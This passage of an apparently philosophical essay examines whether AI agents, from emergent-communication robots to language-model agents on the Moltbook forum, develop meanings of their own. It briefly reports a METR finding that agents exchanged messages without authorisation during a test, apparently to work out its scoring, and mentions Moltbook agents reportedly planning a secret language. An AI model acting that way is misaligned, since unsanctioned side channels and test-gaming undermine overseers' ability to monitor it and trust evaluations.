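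But the task doesn't require communication. Every cell is within eight steps of every corner, and the agents can choose to stay where they are, so each could walk to the treasure and wait for the other. If they start in different corners, the slower one arrives after five or six steps on average, and the 10% of moves that Zhang's program made at random would add only a step or two. Both groups therefore did far worse than competent agents would have done without communicating. Most likely, neither group had learned the task well in 500 rounds of training, and one had learned it somewhat better than the other. Zhang didn't test a group without a channel or one with scrambled messages, so the results don't show that the learned symbols helped.

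The two groups also trained separately. No pair developed its own code and then had to give it up, so the difference can't measure what it costs an agent to translate its thoughts. (Nor did the learned code take "50.5% fewer steps", as the paper's conclusion has it. The fixed code took 50.5% more, which makes the learned code's saving about 34%.)

Zhang reports that the learned code's entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents used the symbols, rose to 2.6 bits. This is impossible, because a choice among four symbols has an entropy of at most log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. The figure also conflicts with Zhang's report that two symbols made up 77% of use after 300 rounds, which allows at most about 1.8 bits. The fixed code used all four symbols about equally, so its entropy should have been close to 2 bits, but Zhang reports 1.8. If the reported shares are right, the agents used the symbols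 less evenly in the learned code than in the fixed one. In any case, as Lowe and colleagues note, entropy doesn't measure signalling or listening.

Zhang's better evidence is that a classifier identified an agent's situation from its symbol 58% of the time, against 25% by chance. But the part of the network that chose the symbols received the positions of the agent and the treasure as input, so the symbols could vary with those positions even before training. Zhang didn't alter any symbols to see whether the partner's movements changed.

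Better performance wouldn't have established the claim about intentionality anyway, because agents with the fixed code also had to learn how to respond to it. By Zhang's standard, its symbols could have come to mean something to them too. The idea that a history of success can give symbols content is close to teleosemantics and may well be right, but this experiment doesn't support it.

### What a convincing experiment would need

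The warehouse could supply a better test if only some robots could see which charger was free at any time:

1. Train some groups with a channel, some without one, and some with scrambled signals, all from scratch. Reward them only for charging.
2. Replace a signal with one from another round. The receiver should go where the substituted signal would normally send it.
3. Separate things that always went together in training, such as grey boxes and electric current, and see which of them keeps the use of the signal going.
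4. Use at least three robots that all send to and receive from one another, and then add a newcomer.

Error is harder to test, because experimenters usually count a signal as false when it disagrees with their own label for the situation. In Wu and Xiao's echo test, the agents instead compared the echo with what they had meant to send. This detects garbled messages but not false ones that arrive intact. When an agent's state changed and it sent a new token, it was updating its report rather than correcting a mistake, because the old token had been true when it was sent.

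One could instead check whether the robots distinguish a false tone from bad luck. Suppose a robot follows a tone and finds another robot at the charger. It can detect how much the other has charged, and so whether it was already there when the tone sounded. A sender with a faulty camera will probably mislead again, while a charger that somebody took a moment ago says nothing against the sender. Robots that want only to charge would therefore benefit from treating the cases differently:

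| What the receiver finds | If the robots respond to false tones | If they respond only to failure |
|---|---|---|
| A free charger | They go on relying on the sender | They go on relying on the sender |
| A robot that arrived after the tone | They go on relying on the sender | They rely on it less |
| A robot that was there before the tone | They rely on the sender less | They rely on it less |

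The second row distinguishes the two possibilities. As a control, the experimenter could give the receiver charging data from a different round, which should make the difference disappear. The experimenter still chooses which physical conditions to vary, but no label is used to train the robots or to determine which tones count as false. If the tone meant "grey cabinet" to the robots, they would lose confidence in a sender on other occasions, and the prediction would fail.

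A negative result would prove less, because on the selection view a tone can be false even if no robot learns to distinguish false tones from unlucky ones.

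## Whether language-model agents talking among themselves depend on human meaning

Agents built from language models start with the vocabulary of their training text, including words like "yellow" and "charger", so they never had to invent a word like "bolima". People had already settled how to use those words, which is why vocabulary and training text were the two human contributions that plainly fixed content in the earlier comparison of agents. Even so, a group of language-model agents left alone might stop relying on what people meant, because its members might come to hold one another to a standard of their own.

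### What the agents' words refer to

Someone who knows only that Giuseppe Peano was a mathematician can ask where Peano was born, and the question is about Peano. Kripke explained this by a chain of use that began with the people who named him, in which each new speaker intended to use the name for the same person. Mandelkern and Linzen extend this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A model receives only text, but people's uses of "Peano" in that text trace back to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him too.

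A critic can object that a model has no intention of following earlier speakers. If that intention isn't required, the model's words might refer only in the way a photocopy's do. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to the rest of language. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that the photocopy comparison has difficulty accounting for how a model can use a new name for a new thing when nobody who wrote its training text ever used that name. They suggest that explaining this may require crediting the model with something like beliefs and intentions, which is easier to accept on a view of the mind like Dennett's.

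Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look instead for a connection between the model's own internal states and the world. On their account, which is close to teleosemantics, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training has given it the function of doing so. Human ratings can supply such a function, since raters tend to prefer true answers. Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can meet this condition without a body or a camera, and that adding a camera wouldn't guarantee meeting it.

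If the ratings depend on how people read the answers, however, people are still fixing the content. Training that rewards a model when its computer code runs correctly depends less on a reader, because the machine that runs the code decides part of the result. (People still choose the tests.)

Bender and Koller (*Climbing towards NLU*, 2020) deny that text alone gives a system any meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk, but when one islander meets a bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is. Searle would agree, and he would say that even a model that had learned to give good advice about bears did not know what a bear is.

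These positions make different predictions about agents that carry on after people have left:

| Position | What the words refer to then | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from human use | Whatever people used them for | A lasting shift in how the agents use a word |
| The model's own training | Whatever success in training depended on | Further learning that rewards another use |
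| No reference | Nothing, as before | Nothing that consists only of exchanging text |

The first row allows change because what a name refers to can shift as people pass it on. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use the name as others did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, which it now names.

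Something similar could happen in a warehouse where language models control the robots. In English, a charger is "free" when nobody is using it. The robots might find that an unoccupied charger with a broken cable is useless, while an occupied one is often available by the time they reach it. If they came to call a charger "free" whenever it could charge them by the time they arrived, an English speaker would count some of their reports as false, but the robots that relied on those reports would get charged.

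### Conventions in groups of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a shared list of letters or random strings. They gained points for picking the same name and lost points otherwise, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

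The groups still came to agree on a name. They settled on some names more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference, so the bias arose from the interaction. A minority that always used a rival name could also overturn an established one.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, that the models' training data described such games and that the models recognised this one, so they may have been reproducing its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues reply that such contamination doesn't rule out self-organisation, and that the dynamics differ from model to model. Both sides may be partly right, because recognising the game can lead a model to aim for agreement but doesn't determine which of several arbitrary strings its group will choose.

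A bigger limitation for the question of meaning is that the "names" don't refer to anything. The players had no colour chip or charger to talk about and only had to match each other's choices. Their convention resembles a community's custom of holding the fork in the left hand. The agents also relied on human meanings to play at all, because they learned what earns points from instructions in English.

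### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when two copies of the model conversed with little or no instruction, nearly every conversation turned to consciousness. Most went on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in Sanskrit, emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

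In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander suggests that a slight leaning in the model builds up because each copy replies to text that already leans the same way. If so, the direction of the conversation comes from training, and two copies are needed only to amplify it.

Either way, the copies' shared drift did not give them a shared standard for using emojis correctly. As far as the report shows, nothing depended on which emoji a copy sent, so neither copy could use one wrongly. Replacing a message with one from another conversation would show whether a copy was responding to the message's content, as Zhang and Emu did with messages about other problems.

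Most agents in use have been given a task. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had exchanged messages without authorisation during a test. According to the report, they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, so their aims still traced back to a task people had set.

### Who was talking on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026, offered far more material. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topical communities, and people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's personality, memory and schedule in text files. At regular intervals, called heartbeats, an agent on Moltbook fetched a checklist from the site and worked through it.

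Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and started planning a secret language. But the security firm Wiz found that the claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and other investigators found that anyone could post as any agent.

To separate human influence from the agents' own activity, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, relied on the heartbeat. An agent that acts on schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will interrupt the rhythm. The measure is

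coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li counted values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human prompting. Of 22,020 agents, 7,807 had posted often enough to classify. About 27% of these looked autonomous, 37% looked human-prompted, and the rest fell in between.

None of six topics that had attracted attention outside the forum began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular posters, one with an agent in the middle range, and two with agents that had posted too little to classify. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four classifiable agents picked at random would still have had a 29% chance of including none that were autonomous by this measure.

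The secret language was one of the unclassifiable cases. Li searched for phrases such as "secret language" and "AI-to-AI", a method that finds agents talking about such a language but not messages written in one.

A security breach closed the site for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm the method. But as Li describes the calculation, it treats the shutdown as an ordinary gap between posts, so every agent that posted both before and after the shutdown would have one long gap. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours would score about 1.6 and be classed as human-prompted, even if it never missed a heartbeat while the site was open.

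Irregular timing can also come from software. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data. By its measure, 99 were irregular, but these agents typically acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest had produced 58,995 posts and comments. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) adds that timing can change when a mention by another agent triggers an agent early or when a laptop shuts down. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence of a person, though regular timing is good evidence of automation.

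People can also control automated accounts. Li traced 32% of all comments in the data to four accounts that one person apparently controlled. These accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of one another.

### How fast human influence fades

According to Li, human influence halves about every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, so it has largely gone after two. The estimate comes from features of the text such as its length:

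| Who started the thread | Average words in the post | Average words two replies down |
|---|---|---|
| Agents classed as human-prompted | 108 | 19 |
| Agents classed as autonomous | 113 | 22 |

Replies became shorter in both kinds of thread, so the shortening doesn't show that human influence was fading. The difference in length between the two kinds would be more informative, and it grew from about 4% to about 14% of the longer text. Promotional material became rarer, falling from 28% of direct comments to 7% of replies to those comments, but this may be because spammers prefer to post where more agents will see them.

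Even a sound estimate would cover only how much humans were prompting the agents at the time. A reply ten steps down a thread would still use English words, follow the site's checklist and come from a model trained on human text.

### Whether the agents answered one another

Agents can't maintain a standard together unless what one says affects another. Several studies measured reciprocity, or how often comments went both ways. Agent A has a link to agent B if A has ever commented on something B wrote, and reciprocity is the share of links that have a matching link in the other direction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers its first month.

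| Study | Data up to | Agents | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Li | 5 February | 22,020 | 91,792 | 405,707 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 148,335 | 1.04 million | 3.16 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | about 120,800 | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

The first figure may be high because the forum was smaller, but the studies also collected their data differently, and Li left out replies to comments. Figures for human platforms are usually between 20% and 70%. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also report low reciprocity. They interpret the posts through Dennett's intentional stance, but they adopt it as a method, so their results can't show that the agents have beliefs.

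Even when posts drew comments, conversations seldom followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply. In 91.4% of those threads, the agent that wrote the post never commented. An agent that never comes back to read the comments will probably not have its mistakes corrected.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting effects of interaction on what agents post. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Relative to a random post from the same day, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. Agents also did not move towards the kinds of post that had earned them upvotes.

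This is a demanding test, since a person who answers a question about cricket may not mention cricket in their next twenty posts. An agent might likewise have understood the post it replied to. But the result does suggest that comments and votes rarely changed an agent's habits in the way a correction should. When Li and colleagues asked the forum which accounts were influential, the agents did not agree and often referred to things that didn't exist.

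### Norms, complaints and instructions

Feng and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that agents develop and enforce community norms. In each of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped posts by similarity. A language model then judged whether the most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. It found at least one such group in 130 communities (69%).

But on the account of shared standards described earlier, a repeated pattern is a norm only if members also treat departures from it as wrong. Some of the groups consisted of near-identical commands for mbc-20, a system for trading digital tokens on the forum. These commands made up 57% of all posts, and 96% of those on 9 February. Feng and colleagues use them to check the language model's judgements, since software can recognise the commands by their format. The check shows that the model can identify posts in a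 fixed format, but a script can produce such posts without any sense of right and wrong.

Their evidence of enforcement is better. They found 886 posts about the token commands in communities meant for other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some came from communities that the commands had never reached. The agents that wrote these posts were at least describing something as out of place.

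Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, say they found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received any downvotes.

Both results can be right. The complaints make up about three in every 10,000 posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and their analysis doesn't show that any offender stopped after reading one. People complain about spam in much the same words, so a model could have learned both the standard and how to protest when someone breaks it from human text.

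Changes to the site's instructions had more visible effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes, including these:

| Date | New instruction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
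| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| About 1 March | Don't post just because time has passed; upvote what you enjoy | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day; comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

They conclude that agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. Some of the evidence is thin. The share of posts about cryptocurrency in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the 83% drop came from agents posting less about everything. The rise in upvotes is tiny and covers four days. New agents still averaged 3.57 first-day posts under a limit of three, so some evidently exceeded it. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

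The checklist probably drove much of the activity, though, since it listed when agents should visit and what they should do there. It worked only because the agents responded to its English sentences roughly as an English speaker would. If the site's operators left and the server kept sending the same file, the agents would still be following a standard that someone wrote, like the machines that copy a table in which signal 7 means "beam in place".

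Owners' descriptions of their agents mattered much less. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its profile and counted a post as a match only if it was closer to the profile than 95% of random pairings. Of the posts, 5.8% matched, compared with the 5% expected by chance. People had described many of these agents' interests, but those descriptions did not determine what the agents talked about.

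### An old word with a new use

Lewis makes the best case for meanings that developed on the forum, by following the word *isnad* through the first twelve days. In Islamic scholarship, an *isnad* is the chain of people who passed on a report about the Prophet Muhammad, and scholars judge the report partly by the reliability of each person in the chain. An agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household, introduced the word on 29 January. Another agent, eudaemon_0, popularised it as a name for the record of who had written and checked a piece of software. A third applied it to the history of an agent's own memory files.

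Other agents later used the word "isnad" in 4,618 posts and comments, 69% of which named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. The agents also used it to draw conclusions. In a discussion of how many of the forum's agents ran on the same model, eudaemon_0 replied to AI-Noon that repeating the same scholar makes a chain longer but adds no support. Using "isnad" this way commits a speaker to a claim about independent witnesses, which is the kind of connection between claims that Brandom requires.

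Timing suggests that software sent these messages. Two of eudaemon_0's comments, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart. But its owner had assigned it to build a security tool, so its interest in checking software didn't arise on the forum.

The new use of "isnad" is also a metaphor that depends on the old one, and human speakers extend words in the same way. Showing that the agents had given the word a meaning of their own would require evidence that they acted on it, for example by refusing software whose chain was false. Lewis documents what they wrote but doesn't record which software they installed. The count may also include copied text, since Holtz found that 34% of all messages in the first days were exact duplicates.

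Newly coined names raise the problem that Lederman and Mahowald describe. Lewis argues that the models on Moltbook finished training before the forum existed, so they learned its name from instructions and posts, not from their training text. One agent, S1nth, wrote that it had named itself that afternoon. If that is true and other agents used the name, the chain of use began with an agent, though it is disputed whether an agent can name anything. Another agent coined a pronoun, "rek~mi", for an "I" reassembled from a summary of an earlier self, but it explained the word in English.

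One exchange does look like a correction. On 4 February, an agent called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had adopted its system of principles. Six minutes later, eudaemon_0 replied that this was false and told readers to check who had written a post before trusting it. No human had to decide whether the announcement was true. But eudaemon_0 was correcting a claim, not the use of a word, so both agents could have been following ordinary English.

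### What became of the forum

The platform's shutdown was temporary, though Li refers to it as a closure. Zerhoudi and colleagues were still collecting new posts in March, and Lewis found the site online in July 2026, when the archived posts Lewis checked were still there.

Of the 53,809 Moltbook agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had fallen silent at least two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. A community can survive such turnover if newcomers learn its ways from existing members, as they did in Steels and Belpaeme's colour game. But Moltbook's newcomers could already use English and got their instructions from the site, so the forum's survival doesn't show that its members were passing on any standard of their own.

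### What would show a standard of the agents' own

As long as agents use words exactly as people do, their behaviour can't reveal whose standard they are following. The informative cases are those in which the two come apart, as with the robots that call an occupied charger "free". Researchers could give a group of language-model agents a long task with real consequences, provide no glossary, and look for these results:

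- **A new use that the instructions don't explain.** The agents regularly call a charger "free" when English speakers wouldn't, and others succeed by relying on these reports.
- **Corrections that reach their target.** When a newcomer calls a charger with a broken cable "free", others object, and it stops doing so. It doesn't stop if the experimenter replaces their objections with messages from an unrelated conversation.
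- **Learning from the group.** New copies of the model begin with the English use and pick up the local one from other agents. The local use continues after newcomers have replaced every original member.
- **Results that can overrule the majority.** If the whole group calls a charger "free" and robots arrive to find no current, the agents withdraw the claim, even though they had all agreed.

The experimenter should also run copies of the model individually on the same task. If they arrive at the same new use of "free", the task or the training explains it. The use might still have content that no person gave it, but the group would not be maintaining it.

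The third result would be more impressive here than in the colour game, where newcomers had no words to unlearn. A language model starts with a strong tendency to use "free" as people do, so the group would have to overcome that tendency in each new member. If the agents never departed from English, the test would show little, because a group with its own standard might have had no reason to change the one it inherited.
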